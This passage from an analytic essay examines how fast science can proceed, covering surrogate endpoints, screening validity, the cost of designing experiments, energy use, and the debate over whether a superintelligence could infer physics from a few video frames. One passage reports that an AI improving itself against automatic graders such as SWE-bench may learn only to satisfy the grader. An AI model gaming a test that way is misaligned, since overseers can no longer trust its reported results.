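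A stricter standard is to do nearly as well as possible on easy problems too, where one option is far better than the rest. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that a number of batches proportional to log *T* is enough, and that running one trial per batch instead lowers expected regret by at most a constant factor.

These theorems cover repeated choices among options that exist from the start, not research in which one result makes the next experiment possible. A chemist cannot test a compound before working out how to make it, and a biologist cannot block a protein that nobody has identified. In such cases the number of rounds depends on how many discoveries must be made in sequence, and running more experiments in each round may not reduce it.

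### Waiting that more machines cannot shorten

Running tests side by side produces more results per day, but each result takes as long as before. A cell culture that doubles once a day needs ten days to grow a thousandfold. Testing whether a metal part survives ten million load cycles takes almost six days at 20 cycles a second. Mice take two or three years to grow old, and people take decades.

Enrolling more patients in a clinical trial shortens part of the wait. If a tenth of patients die each year and a trial needs 100 deaths to compare two drugs, it will reach that number in about a year with 1,000 patients and in about three months with 4,000. But if the better drug starts to save lives only in the third year of treatment, a three-month trial won't show this, however many patients it enrolls.

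Slow outcomes also make it harder to adapt a trial while it is running. Many trials include interim analyses so that researchers can stop early if a drug is clearly working or failing. *Dual-Criterion Approach Incorporating Historical Information to Seek Accelerated Approval* points out that in fields such as cancer, too few patients may have reached the outcome by then for an informed decision. By the time the results are clear, the researchers may have enrolled everyone and have little left to redesign.

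### Faster proxies

Experimenters can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring something that changes sooner. Medical researchers call such a proxy a surrogate endpoint. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives high blood pressure as a well-accepted example. Lowering it brings the patient no immediate benefit, but large trials had shown that doing so reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. Researchers testing a new blood-pressure drug therefore need to show only that it lowers blood pressure.

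Cancer researchers often measure how long patients live before the disease gets worse, instead of how long they live. In a study of metastatic breast cancer cited in *Value of Adaptive Trials and Surrogate Endpoints for Clinical Decision-Making*, the median time was 7.1 months until the disease got worse and 21.6 months until death. The time saved over a whole trial may be smaller than this gap, since recruitment and analysis take time with either measure. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* cites a median saving of about 11 months.

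Proxies also make effects easier to detect, because the events they count are more common. In simulated trials of cancer screening, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found that counting advanced cancers detected a real benefit 76 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for counting deaths. A trial that finds fewer advanced cancers but no clear fall in deaths may therefore have been too small to detect one, so it doesn't prove that the proxy is bad.

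Other proxies have misled doctors badly. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists several cases:

- After heart attacks, certain drugs reduced irregular heartbeats but increased sudden deaths.
- Hormone replacement therapy improved women's blood fats, but heart attacks became more common.
- Fluoride made bones denser, yet patients had more fractures.

Each proxy had seemed reasonable because it was associated with the outcome among untreated people. But a treatment can change the proxy without changing the cause of the outcome, or can do harm in another way. The cancer drug bevacizumab was approved for breast cancer after one trial showed that it delayed the disease. Later trials found a smaller delay, no gain in survival and more side effects, and the approval was withdrawn.

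Such doubts can last for years. According to *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, 67 per cent of US cancer approvals from 2008 to 2012 relied on a surrogate. After about four and a half years on the market, 86 per cent of those drugs had either failed to show a survival gain or had an unknown effect on survival. The figure does not show that most of them were useless, because it includes drugs that nobody had tested properly.

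Researchers can validate a proxy only by comparing it with the slow outcome across earlier trials. Under one German framework, described in *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a proxy is highly reliable if the low end of the margin of error for its correlation with the slow outcome is at least 0.85, and invalid if the high end is 0.70 or less. The paper also recommends repeating the check for each class of drug. A proxy therefore saves the most time where others have already done the slow experiments, and the least where a treatment works in a completely new way.

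### Better tests or more candidates

Cheap proxies let researchers test far more candidates, but this helps only if the proxies are accurate enough. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models this trade-off for drug discovery. It defines a test's predictive validity as the correlation between its scores and the final outcome, such as success in patients. In much of the range studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved decisions more than testing ten times as many candidates, and in some cases it could outweigh testing a hundred times as many.

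A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that test scores and true quality both follow bell curves, and that a researcher picks the candidate with the highest score. On average, that candidate's true quality, in standard deviations above the mean, is its score multiplied by the correlation between scores and quality. The top score averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean among 1,000 candidates and 3.85 among 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, testing 10,000 candidates therefore yields one that is 1.93 standard deviations better than average. A test with a correlation of 0.6 does about as well with 1,000. If the correlation is only 0.1, going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 raises the result from 0.32 to 0.39, which hardly justifies 9,000 more tests.

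Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good one. Scannell and Bosley considered a case in which a tenth of candidates are truly good and a tenth pass each test. With one test whose results have a correlation of 0.9 with the candidates' true quality, a researcher screens 14 candidates for every good one found. The number rises to 33 with two tests that each have a correlation of 0.7, and to 70 with three tests at 0.6. The single accurate test also lets through a smaller share of bad candidates.

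Scannell and Bosley use the model to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year during the 1980s and 1990s. They suggest that a good test for a disease tends to lead to a good treatment, so researchers found treatments for the diseases with good tests and moved on to diseases with worse ones. This is a hypothesis, and regulation and competition from existing drugs may also have contributed.

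Screening every candidate with the same test is close to trial and error, since no result affects what the researcher tries next. But choosing or building the test requires design, and in this model that design can matter more than the number of candidates. Testing more candidates helps when the test is already accurate and good candidates are rare.

### When choosing an experiment pays for itself

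Choosing an experiment carefully also has a cost. Suppose trial and error needs *N* experiments, each costing *e* to run, and choosing them costs nothing. A designed approach needs only *n* experiments, but each costs *c* to choose as well as *e* to run. Design is cheaper when

*n*(*c* + *e*) < *N* × *e*

Dividing both sides by *n* × *e* gives the break-even rule:

*N*/*n* > 1 + *c*/*e*

The left side is the acceleration factor. If choosing an experiment takes as long as running it, design has to halve the number of experiments to break even. If choosing takes a tenth as long, reducing the number by a factor of 1.1 is enough. The same rule works for money and energy, but design may save one of the three and not another.

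In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target colour, and each experiment took about four and a half minutes. Choosing the next mixture took 16 seconds on average with Bayesian optimisation and 19 seconds with a language model that could write and run code. Even for the slower method, *c*/*e* is 19/270, or 0.07, so design saves time if it reduces the number of experiments by a factor of more than 1.07.

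The language model cost $20.83 for 144 choices, or about 14 cents each. The break-even factor is 1.14 if the dye, pipette tips and wear on the machine cost a dollar per experiment, and 2 if they cost 14 cents.

The longer an experiment takes, the less it matters how long it took to choose. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) reports 23 automated chemistry experiments that took 18.2 hours, or about 47 minutes each. Spending 19 seconds choosing each experiment would add less than 1 per cent to that time. Each run used 13.6 milligrams of the main ingredient, so time was probably scarcer than material. The laboratory also submitted seven runs that are not among the 23, including three whose analysis failed, and a full account of the resources used has to include them.

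In a fast simulation, by contrast, designing experiments can take more time than it saves. If a simulated experiment takes a hundredth of a second and choosing one takes 16 seconds, design must cut the number of experiments more than 1,600-fold to save time. Trial and error can therefore be sensible in a simulator even for a problem where it would be wasteful in a laboratory.

The rule leaves out the time, energy and money needed to set up the method. If a programmer spends 40 hours writing an optimiser, it has to avoid more than 500 of the dye experiments to make up that time. The rule also assumes that experiments run one after another. If they run in parallel, *N* and *n* should be the numbers of rounds when the aim is to save time, and the numbers of experiments when the aim is to save money or energy.

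### How much energy experiments use

Researchers rarely measure how much energy a robot uses to complete a task. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025) reviewed 79 studies and found only four that reported energy per unit of work, such as per metre travelled. Existing measurements suggest that small robots use modest amounts of energy.

| Robot arm | Measured energy or power |
|---|---|
| Dobot | about 16 watts, idle or moving; 22 watts with its suction pump on |
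| UR3e | 37 watts idle; about 110 to 200 joules per movement |
| Franka Emika Panda | 312 to 1,049 joules per movement |

The Dobot figures come from *Data-Driven Energy Modeling of Industrial IoT Systems* (2025) and the UR3e figures from *Verification and Optimization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). In *Energy Consumption in Robotics* (2024), Petrichenko, Lokstein and colleagues measured the Franka arm and found that about 95 per cent of its power went on overheads such as the control system. A horizontal movement used 814 joules when it took 8.6 seconds and 312 joules when it took 3.2 seconds, so working faster saved energy. Larger machines need more power. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) gives 0.25 to 0.31 kilowatts as typical for arms that work alongside people, and peaks of up to 12 kilowatts for heavy industrial robots.

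Random exploration needed roughly a million attempts for the 20-choice combination lock. At 936 joules and 9.7 seconds per attempt, the figures for one of the Franka arm's slower movements, a million attempts would use about 260 kilowatt-hours and take 112 days without a break. At an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $52. Replacing worn parts and paying someone to reset the equipment for 112 days would cost far more. A simulator that needed one second per attempt on a 121-watt computer would use about 34 kilowatt-hours for a million attempts and take under 12 days.

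Computing can use more energy than the robot it controls. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained robots on physical tasks with an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data and two Nvidia H200 processors. At their rated maximum of 700 watts each, the processors would use an estimated 0.45 kilowatt-hours (1.4 kW × 0.32 h), compared with 0.03 to 0.1 kilowatt-hours for an arm drawing 0.1 to 0.3 kilowatts. Pauses for resets and further computation would add to both figures.

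The break-even rule also applies to energy, again only as an estimate. If Qin and colleagues' robot draws 100 watts, about as much as the Franka arm, a 270-second experiment uses 27 kilojoules. If the language model runs on a server with eight 700-watt processors that handles no other requests, the server uses 106 kilojoules in 19 seconds. Commercial servers usually handle many requests at once, so the second row of the table divides that figure by 20.

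| Way of choosing | Estimated energy per choice | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation, 16 seconds on a 121-watt computer | 1.9 kJ | 1.07 |
| Language model, server shared by 20 requests | 5.3 kJ | 1.2 |
| Language model, server to itself | 106 kJ | 4.9 |

A language model with a server to itself could therefore take less time than trial and error on this task but use more energy, if it cut the number of experiments by a factor of less than 4.9.

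These estimates leave out the building, which often uses more energy than the experiments. *(Un)Sustainable Science* (2025) attributes most of the energy use in research laboratories to air circulation and cold storage. Smith, Bebbington and colleagues (2025), in *Students as carbon accountants*, metered the equipment in a laboratory that studies fruit-fly nerves. Their readings for one imaging set-up add up to about 0.14 kilowatt-hours for an hour's experiment. Over a year, one student's 151 experiments caused 0.64 kilograms of greenhouse-gas emissions, out of about 18 kilograms for all of the student's research, excluding travel and purchases. Equipment that was always on accounted for the largest share of that total.

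A slow search can therefore use more energy than a fast one that needs more tests. Suppose each test in the search for a threshold uses 0.14 kilowatt-hours and the laboratory draws a constant 1 kilowatt for cooling, ventilation and storage. The 20-day search would use about 483 kilowatt-hours, nearly all of it for the building. The six-day search would use about 152 and the three-day search about 114, despite its 297 tests. Testing every position in one day would use about 140,000. But if the laboratory would be running anyway, only the energy for the tests counts, and halving uses the least.

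Physics sets a far lower limit on the energy needed. Erasing one bit of memory so that it can record a new result takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A 312-joule arm movement that provides one bit of information uses about 10²³ times as much, so in practice this limit doesn't restrict how fast or cheaply an AI could learn from experiments.

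## Arguments over how far reasoning can replace experiments

When an experiment takes much more time or money than the thinking that goes into choosing it, a learner benefits from thinking longer and experimenting less. An AI that thinks quickly and cheaply could replace many experiments with reasoning, but people disagree about how many. Some argue that a powerful enough mind could work out the laws of physics from a few frames of video. Others argue that most abilities come only from practice in the real world. Both sides rely mainly on thought experiments, history and rough calculations.

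### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, made the boldest claim for what reasoning alone can do in *That Alien Message* (2008). Most of it is a story set in a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a binary pattern, and in about a month and a half astronomers collect 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of numbers. A new grid arrives every ten years. After the first, the two leading theories are that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton, a simple program that updates a grid step by step. The first 128 bits of the second grid rule out the automaton. From the third grid, the physicists learn how the objects' speeds are changing and have to revise their equations, but the fourth adds little.

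Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He does not claim that three frames would prove the theory. It might rank below Newton's, but it would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". The AI might even guess it from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

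Three is the smallest number of frames that can show acceleration. If the apple's positions in three frames are *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and the frames are a time Δ*t* apart, its acceleration is

*a* = (*x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁) / Δ*t*²

In a video shot at 30 frames a second, an apple released in the first frame falls 5.4 millimetres by the second frame and another 16.3 by the third. The 10.9-millimetre difference between those distances gives a gravitational acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared.

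The claim depends on several premises. The ideal learner in Yudkowsky's argument uses Solomonoff induction, a formal method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and favours the simple ones. Roughly, a hypothesis that takes *L* bits to describe starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. The method would require infinite computing power, so Yudkowsky treats it as a theoretical limit. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to that limit, but he does not trust himself to rule it out. He also assumes that the laws of physics are simple in absolute terms and that mathematicians can invent the tools in advance, as Riemann did with the curved geometry that Einstein later used. Finally, he allows a great deal of thinking time, comparable to a human civilisation having ten years to study each frame.

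On these premises the data look plentiful. One supporter of the argument guesses that a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, is enough to write down the basic laws of physics, and a single grid in the story contains more than 500 times as many. But an observation helps a learner choose between two laws only if they predict different observations. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the frames = odds before × likelihood ratio

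The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the frames are under one law than under the other. If both laws predict the same pixels, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. If general relativity takes 100 bits more to describe than a rival that fits equally well, it starts at odds of about one to 10³⁰, and more such frames will not improve them. Whether it counts as "under consideration" depends on how many hypotheses the learner keeps, not on the frames of the apple. Yudkowsky's claim, read literally, could therefore be true without reducing the need for experiments.

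### What the frames leave open

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal (2023) examined a stronger reading of Yudkowsky's claim. On this reading, the AI would rate Newtonian gravity as highly probable after seeing three frames, and would give general relativity a decent chance after seeing single images of an apple and some grass. titotal acknowledges that Yudkowsky may have meant something weaker, but argues that the equations of gravity are useful only if the AI has some reason to believe them, since a monkey at a typewriter could also write them down.

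titotal grants that the AI can decode the image file, which is not a trivial step. The first frame then rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly before the second frame, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. From this the AI could infer a solid object in three dimensions. The third frame shows that the object's speed can change. A few more frames make constant acceleration very likely, and after that the returns diminish quickly, because frame 2,001 contains almost nothing that the AI could not have predicted from the first 2,000.

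Many different laws would produce the same few frames:

- Objects accelerate downwards unless something stops them.
- The ground pulls on everything in a way that gives every object the same acceleration.
- The camera is in a spaceship that is accelerating upwards.
- Objects have an unseen property, similar to electric charge, that draws them to the ground.
- All masses attract each other, and a gigantic mass lies out of view.

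Only the last is Newton's theory, and it needs an unseen planet about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Constant downward acceleration needs only one short formula, so a learner that favours simplicity would prefer it.

Even a learner that had settled on attraction between masses could not tell from a webcam video of a falling apple how the force depends on distance. In Newton's theory, the force weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, so the apple speeds up very slightly more than it would under a constant pull. Over a fall of one metre, the difference in position is about 0.05 micrometres. If the webcam's 1,080 rows of pixels cover that metre, the difference is less than a ten-thousandth of a pixel, and a force that weakened with the cube of the distance would look the same.

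Two apples falling side by side might even count against Newton's law of gravitation, since they do not visibly move towards each other. titotal considers two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart. Their attraction is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them little more than a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetical slip that does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. To measure such a force in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to use a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate twisting balance, enclosed to keep out draughts. This was a designed experiment, because he built the apparatus to isolate one quantity, and nobody would get its result by chance from a video of falling apples.

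General relativity would be even harder to infer. For an apple near the ground, its predictions differ from Newton's by at most about one part in a billion. It also takes longer to specify, because it needs curved spacetime, while Newton's theory needs only ordinary space and a single clock. Some defenders reply that Einstein's equations are short in the right notation, and that the relevant measure is the length of the law, not the work of calculating with it. That measure is reasonable, but the compact notation relies on many definitions, which add to the law's length. General relativity becomes a natural idea for someone who already knows how light and electromagnetism behave, which three frames of an apple don't show.

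A still picture of a bent blade of grass shows a downward pull, but the blade's shape depends on the pull relative to the stiffness of the grass. If gravity and the stiffness both doubled, the blade would bend the same way, so an AI would need a separate measurement of one to find the other.

titotal finally reveals that both sample images in the essay are computer graphics, made without Newton's law or Einstein's. An AI that confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

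### Light, shadows and the rules behind the pixels

Readers of titotal's essay replied that the apple's fall is a small part of what a photograph contains. Shadows show where the light comes from and roughly how large its source is. Drops of water on the apple bend light. A cheap lens bends each colour by a slightly different amount, which leaves coloured fringes. These could suggest that the three numbers stored for each pixel measure the same thing at different frequencies. An AI might then work out the laws of electromagnetism and then relativity, or it might study how the brightness of a hot object varies with frequency, the problem that led physicists to quantum theory.

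These replies make it plausible that an AI could learn a lot of optics from one good photograph. The later steps are harder, because a webcam reduces the light reaching each pixel to three totals, for red, green and blue, and many different spectra produce the same three totals. titotal adds that the brightness curve depends on temperature, which the AI cannot measure. A spectrograph, which splits light into hundreds of narrow bands, would help far more than more thinking about the same three totals.

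Another reply concerns the rules that connect laws to pixels. Solomonoff induction judges the length of a complete explanation of the image, and the laws are only part of that:

total length = laws + everything needed to get from the laws to the pixels

The second term has to include a planet, an apple, a light source, a lens, a file format and the camera's position. It is probably much longer than the first, so an AI might accept more complicated laws if they shortened the second term. For example, a program that draws a shaded red disc and moves it downwards needs no atoms or planets. Defenders answer that the connecting rules might fit into a few megabytes, which a longer video would easily supply. They also argue that apples, grass and people who build cameras could not exist under most simple laws, so the picture's existence is evidence. This argument would carry some weight if the AI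 knew that the image was a photograph, but titotal's computer graphics show why it could not be sure.

Members of the forum where Yudkowsky published his story have tried a small version of the decoding problem. One of them disguised a picture as a transmission from an alien sensor, with an unfamiliar number format, error-checking bits and added noise. Another worked out the format, recovered the picture (a piece of the metal bismuth) and identified how the noise had arisen. But the solver's most compact description of the file contained no model of the metal or the lighting, because a general-purpose compression program could describe the file in less space. The solver also already knew a lot about cameras and human file formats. The exercise supports Yudkowsky's view that a patient mind can find a surprising amount of structure in raw data, but not the idea that this structure leads to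 the laws of physics.

### Substitutes for experiments

A real AI would have centuries of recorded measurements, not just three frames, and could ask for more. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more practical case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that experiments can be a bottleneck, just as a faster journey to the shop doesn't shorten the hour a shopper spends picking out items. But they think this comparison is too pessimistic, because a clever planner can shorten that hour too.

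They first suggest looking for the answer in old data, as engineers do when they train a robot entirely in simulation. Failing that, an AI could find a test that is just as reliable but faster. They point out that a civilisation with spaceflight could check general relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. A clock on a navigation satellite gains about 38 millionths of a second a day on one at ground level, which an atomic clock easily detects. The test is fast only for people who already have rockets and atomic clocks, so the time it saves must be weighed against the decades others spent developing them.

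An AI could also run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and combine the results. This works well when the errors are independent, because they tend to cancel, but it fails when all the tests share the same fault. For example, a thousand measurements of bone density would not have revealed that fluoride causes fractures.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest testing many things at once and leaving the AI to untangle the results. Hotelling's weighing scheme, which puts four objects on the balance in every weighing, is a simple case. More speculatively, they propose building faster laboratory equipment out of living things. An AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering the drugs one by one. It might also order a bacterium that responds to radio signals, which it could instruct without waiting for a technician. Engineering such a bacterium would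 itself probably take many experiments.

The last option is to skip the test and build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky and Soares cite GPS satellites, which they describe as having two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not. This precaution is sensible for one uncertain question with two possible answers, but ten independent questions of that kind have 1,024 combinations of answers, and a device that works for all of them may be impossible to build. The approach also depends on one of the designer's hypotheses being true.

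Most of these options are at the designed end of the scale, and so is the paper's example of space probes. Because failure is expensive, engineers plan a probe carefully, pack in many instruments and allow for new experiments by remote control. Software engineers, whose experiments are cheap, rely much more on trial and error. The contrast supports the claim that people substitute thought for experiments when experiments are expensive. But engineers can design a probe so carefully because they know the relevant physics well and can test the parts on Earth.

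The supplement cites the Human Genome Project as evidence that intelligent people can remove bottlenecks. Planners expected the project to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. The improvement came from better methods and equipment for reading DNA, but researchers still had to read the sequence because nobody found a way to deduce it.

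### How much data Einstein had

Yudkowsky and Soares also use general relativity to argue that waiting for experiments may be unnecessary. In 1919, Frank Watson Dyson and Arthur Eddington organised observations of stars near the Sun during a total eclipse, and the results agreed with Einstein's prediction of how much the Sun's gravity bends light. The supplement states that this test came eight years after the theory. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, so the gap was about three and a half years. Eight years is correct only if one counts from 1911, when an earlier version of his theory predicted half as much bending.

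They argue that the wait, however long, did not hold up science, because general relativity already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. The argument is sound, because an observation supports a theory equally whether it came before or after the theory, provided that nobody adjusted the theory to fit it. General relativity had no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to match Mercury's orbit. Scientists prefer new predictions largely because people are good at fitting explanations to results they already know.

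But the Mercury data took a long time to collect. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves about 43 arcseconds further each century than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives an older estimate of 38). An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The discrepancy grows by less than half an arcsecond a year, so if astronomers could locate that point only to within five arcseconds, they would need more than a decade of observations before the discrepancy exceeded their error. They also had to calculate and subtract the much larger effects of the other planets.

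*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes experiments that Einstein could also draw on. Michelson and Morley had looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light, and found none. Others had tested whether the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Newton confirmed that it does to one part in a thousand, Laplace to one in ten million and Eötvös to one in a billion.

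Because of that equality, nobody inside a closed spaceship can distinguish gravity from acceleration, and Einstein built general relativity on this idea. The ambiguity that titotal finds in the apple video was thus one of Einstein's starting points, which partly vindicates Yudkowsky. But Einstein had good evidence, which a webcam cannot supply, that the equality was almost exact and held for different materials.

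Einstein's achievement therefore shows that one person can make a lot of progress without new experiments when earlier researchers have already made the right measurements. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, adds that the known facts did not determine the theory, since astronomers had explained Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan. He concludes that Einstein needed a creative leap, helped by imagining physical situations, and argues that large language models are structurally incapable of such a leap.

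Several teams have begun to test whether AI can make discoveries in physics by reasoning from existing knowledge. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it discovers general relativity. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports on similar attempts. One researcher trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it later clues, including Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the quantum idea, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics without following the reasoning. Another team tried to exclude everything after 1930 from its model's training data, but the model could answer some questions about the 1950s, so later knowledge had evidently leaked in. These models had far less text to learn from than the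 leading ones, so their failures do not show what a stronger system could do.

张 also describes a test with plentiful data, in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's laws. Unlike the apple video, the orbits showed how gravity changes with distance. The model still failed to find the single law behind them and produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. In that case the model needed better reasoning, and more observations of the same kind might not have helped.

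### Skills that need practice

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives another argument against replacing experience with thought. Reed doubts that AI systems would quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything if they took over AI research and rapidly improved each other inside a data centre. He argues that people and machines become good at most things only by practising them, and that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. Learning by practice is much closer to trial and error than to designed experiments.

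Reed's main exception is programming. Programs are text, so a model trained on them has seen examples of the work itself. For most other jobs, the training data contain descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He also doubts that an AI could design a better military drone without getting advice from the front line or watching its first prototypes crash.

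One reply is that future AI may be far more sample-efficient, meaning that it learns more from each example. Reed answers that greater efficiency does not help if there are no relevant examples. He is right about facts that no available data bear on, but his argument is harder to apply to skills, because related experience usually helps. A chemist who has never run a particular reaction can still draw on experience with others. Efficiency also becomes very valuable as soon as some data arrive. An AI that needed ten test flights where a human team needed a thousand would still depend on the real world, but for a much shorter time.

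AI can also practice in simulations. Reed argues that researchers cannot tell whether a simulated success is real without checking it against the world. As an example, he reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. An AI that improves itself against such a test may learn little beyond how to satisfy the grader. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

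He adds that some information does not exist until people act. Nobody can simulate which product customers will prefer if the customers have not yet had to choose. This argument is strong for markets and politics but weaker for physics or chemistry. A reaction's yield does not depend on anyone's preferences, and a simulator can predict it if it represents the relevant chemistry accurately enough.

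Chess and mathematics are at the opposite extreme, since a computer can check every move or proof without any contact with the world. 张 reports that an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, but Reed's objection hardly applies to mathematics.

Reed also considers an AI that leaves the data centre knowing little but learns extremely fast on the job. He questions whether anyone could develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This is the least secure part of his case, because a learning method developed on programming, mathematics and simulated tasks might also work elsewhere, and only a trial could show whether it does. Reed calls part of his argument a guess, and he expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, through wide use of AI in the real economy.

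### Knowing the laws and knowing the facts

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate the fundamental laws of physics from the facts those laws leave open. The laws are the same everywhere and can be written in a few lines. Most of what a biologist or engineer needs to know is contingent, meaning that it could have been different under the same laws. The human genome, for example, has about three billion letters, each one of four, so recording it takes up to six billion bits. No one could deduce that sequence from the laws alone, because they also allow the genomes of mice and oak trees.

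Even someone who knows the laws and the starting conditions may be unable to predict what happens. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls one obstacle computational irreducibility, meaning that for some systems the only way to find the outcome is to apply the rules step by step. If each step takes more time or energy to simulate than it takes in nature, running the experiment is faster or uses less energy.

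In a warm flask, millions of bacteria can each divide in 20 minutes, but a rough estimate suggests that simulating a single division atom by atom would take far longer. A bacterium contains about 10¹¹ atoms. Simulations of moving atoms typically advance by about a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, at each step, so simulating 20 minutes takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ steps. At 100 arithmetic operations per atom per step, that comes to about 10³¹ operations. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need almost 400,000 years, and at 20 megawatts it would use about twice as much electricity as the world generates in a year. A computer a billion times as fast would still take more than three hours.

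The simulation would also need the starting position of every atom, which nobody can measure. It would treat atoms as simple particles, which is often too crude for chemical reactions. An exact quantum calculation is far more demanding. Describing *n* interacting particles that each have two possible states can take 2ⁿ numbers, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 particles and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300, which is far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Quantum computers could avoid storing all those numbers, but they would not supply the missing facts about the cell.

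Scientists rarely need to simulate every atom, however. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand from the measured strength of its steel, and an astronomer can predict an eclipse without modelling the inside of the Moon. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds, and often saves months of laboratory work. It learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined over several decades. All these shortcuts depend on earlier measurements.

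A superintelligent biologist could therefore look for simpler models of the cell, work out where they disagree and measure only what would decide between them. It would probably not start from the laws of physics, and it would not need to run every experiment that people would. The number of experiments left would depend on how much of the cell's behaviour such models capture, which nobody can establish by argument alone.

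## Laboratory comparisons of random, scheduled and adaptive experiments

When researchers want a better recipe rather than an explanation, they can measure how many experiments an adaptive method saves by comparing it with a reference method. Adesiji and colleagues collected such comparisons in their 2025 review of self-driving laboratories. The typical adaptive search needed about a sixth as many experiments as its reference method. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, largely because many of the reference methods were poor.

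The reviewers found 4,245 publications on benchmarks of Bayesian optimisation, most of which came from outside materials science and used artificial test problems. A narrower search for self-driving laboratories produced 111 studies, about 40 per cent of which compared their method with another. The review covers 42 studies and 63 comparisons, and it lists 33 acceleration factors. Almost all the studies used Bayesian optimisation.

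### How to read a comparison

As a formula, the acceleration factor for a given target is:

acceleration factor = *n*(reference) / *n*(adaptive)

The enhancement factor compares the two searches' best results after the same number of experiments:

enhancement factor = *y*(adaptive) / *y*(reference)

Suppose an adaptive search reaches a 90 per cent yield after 20 experiments, while a random search reaches 75 per cent after 20 experiments and 90 per cent after 100. The acceleration factor is 100/20, or 5, because the adaptive search reaches 90 per cent in a fifth as many experiments. The enhancement factor after 20 experiments is 90/75, or 1.2, because the adaptive search's yield is then 20 per cent higher.

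A formula describes the typical progress of random search. If *F*(*y*) is the share of all possible recipes that yield *y* or less, the typical best yield after *n* random experiments satisfies

*F*(*y*)ⁿ = 1/2

After ten experiments, the best recipe so far is typically in the top 7 per cent, and after 100 it is in the top 0.7 per cent.

The enhancement factor over random search cannot exceed the best possible result divided by the median, because even the first random pick typically gives the median result. If the median yield is 60 per cent and the best is 96 per cent, no method can score above 1.6. The factor also depends on the scale of measurement. For example, 20 °C is twice 10 °C, but in kelvin the two temperatures differ by less than 4 per cent.

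The acceleration factor avoids these problems but depends on the target. The review describes a study in which Gongora and colleagues looked for the toughest version of a small structure with four adjustable features. Their reference was a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. When the target was the toughest design in the grid, Bayesian optimisation needed 18 times fewer experiments. When the target was the best design that Bayesian optimisation found within a time limit, the factor was 56. The enhancement factor in the same study was only 1.2.

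Comparisons also differ in where the results come from. In a physical comparison, researchers run both searches with real experiments. In a retrospective one, a program replays the searches on stored results, revealing each result only when the method selects that setting. In a computational one, a simulation supplies the results. Adesiji and colleagues consider physical comparisons the most informative because they include the variation of real laboratory work, but they cost the most. A replay is cheap and can be repeated many times, but the method can choose only settings that someone has already tested. Of the 33 acceleration factors in the review, seven come from physical comparisons, 19 from retrospective ones and seven from computational ones.

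### Gains across the review

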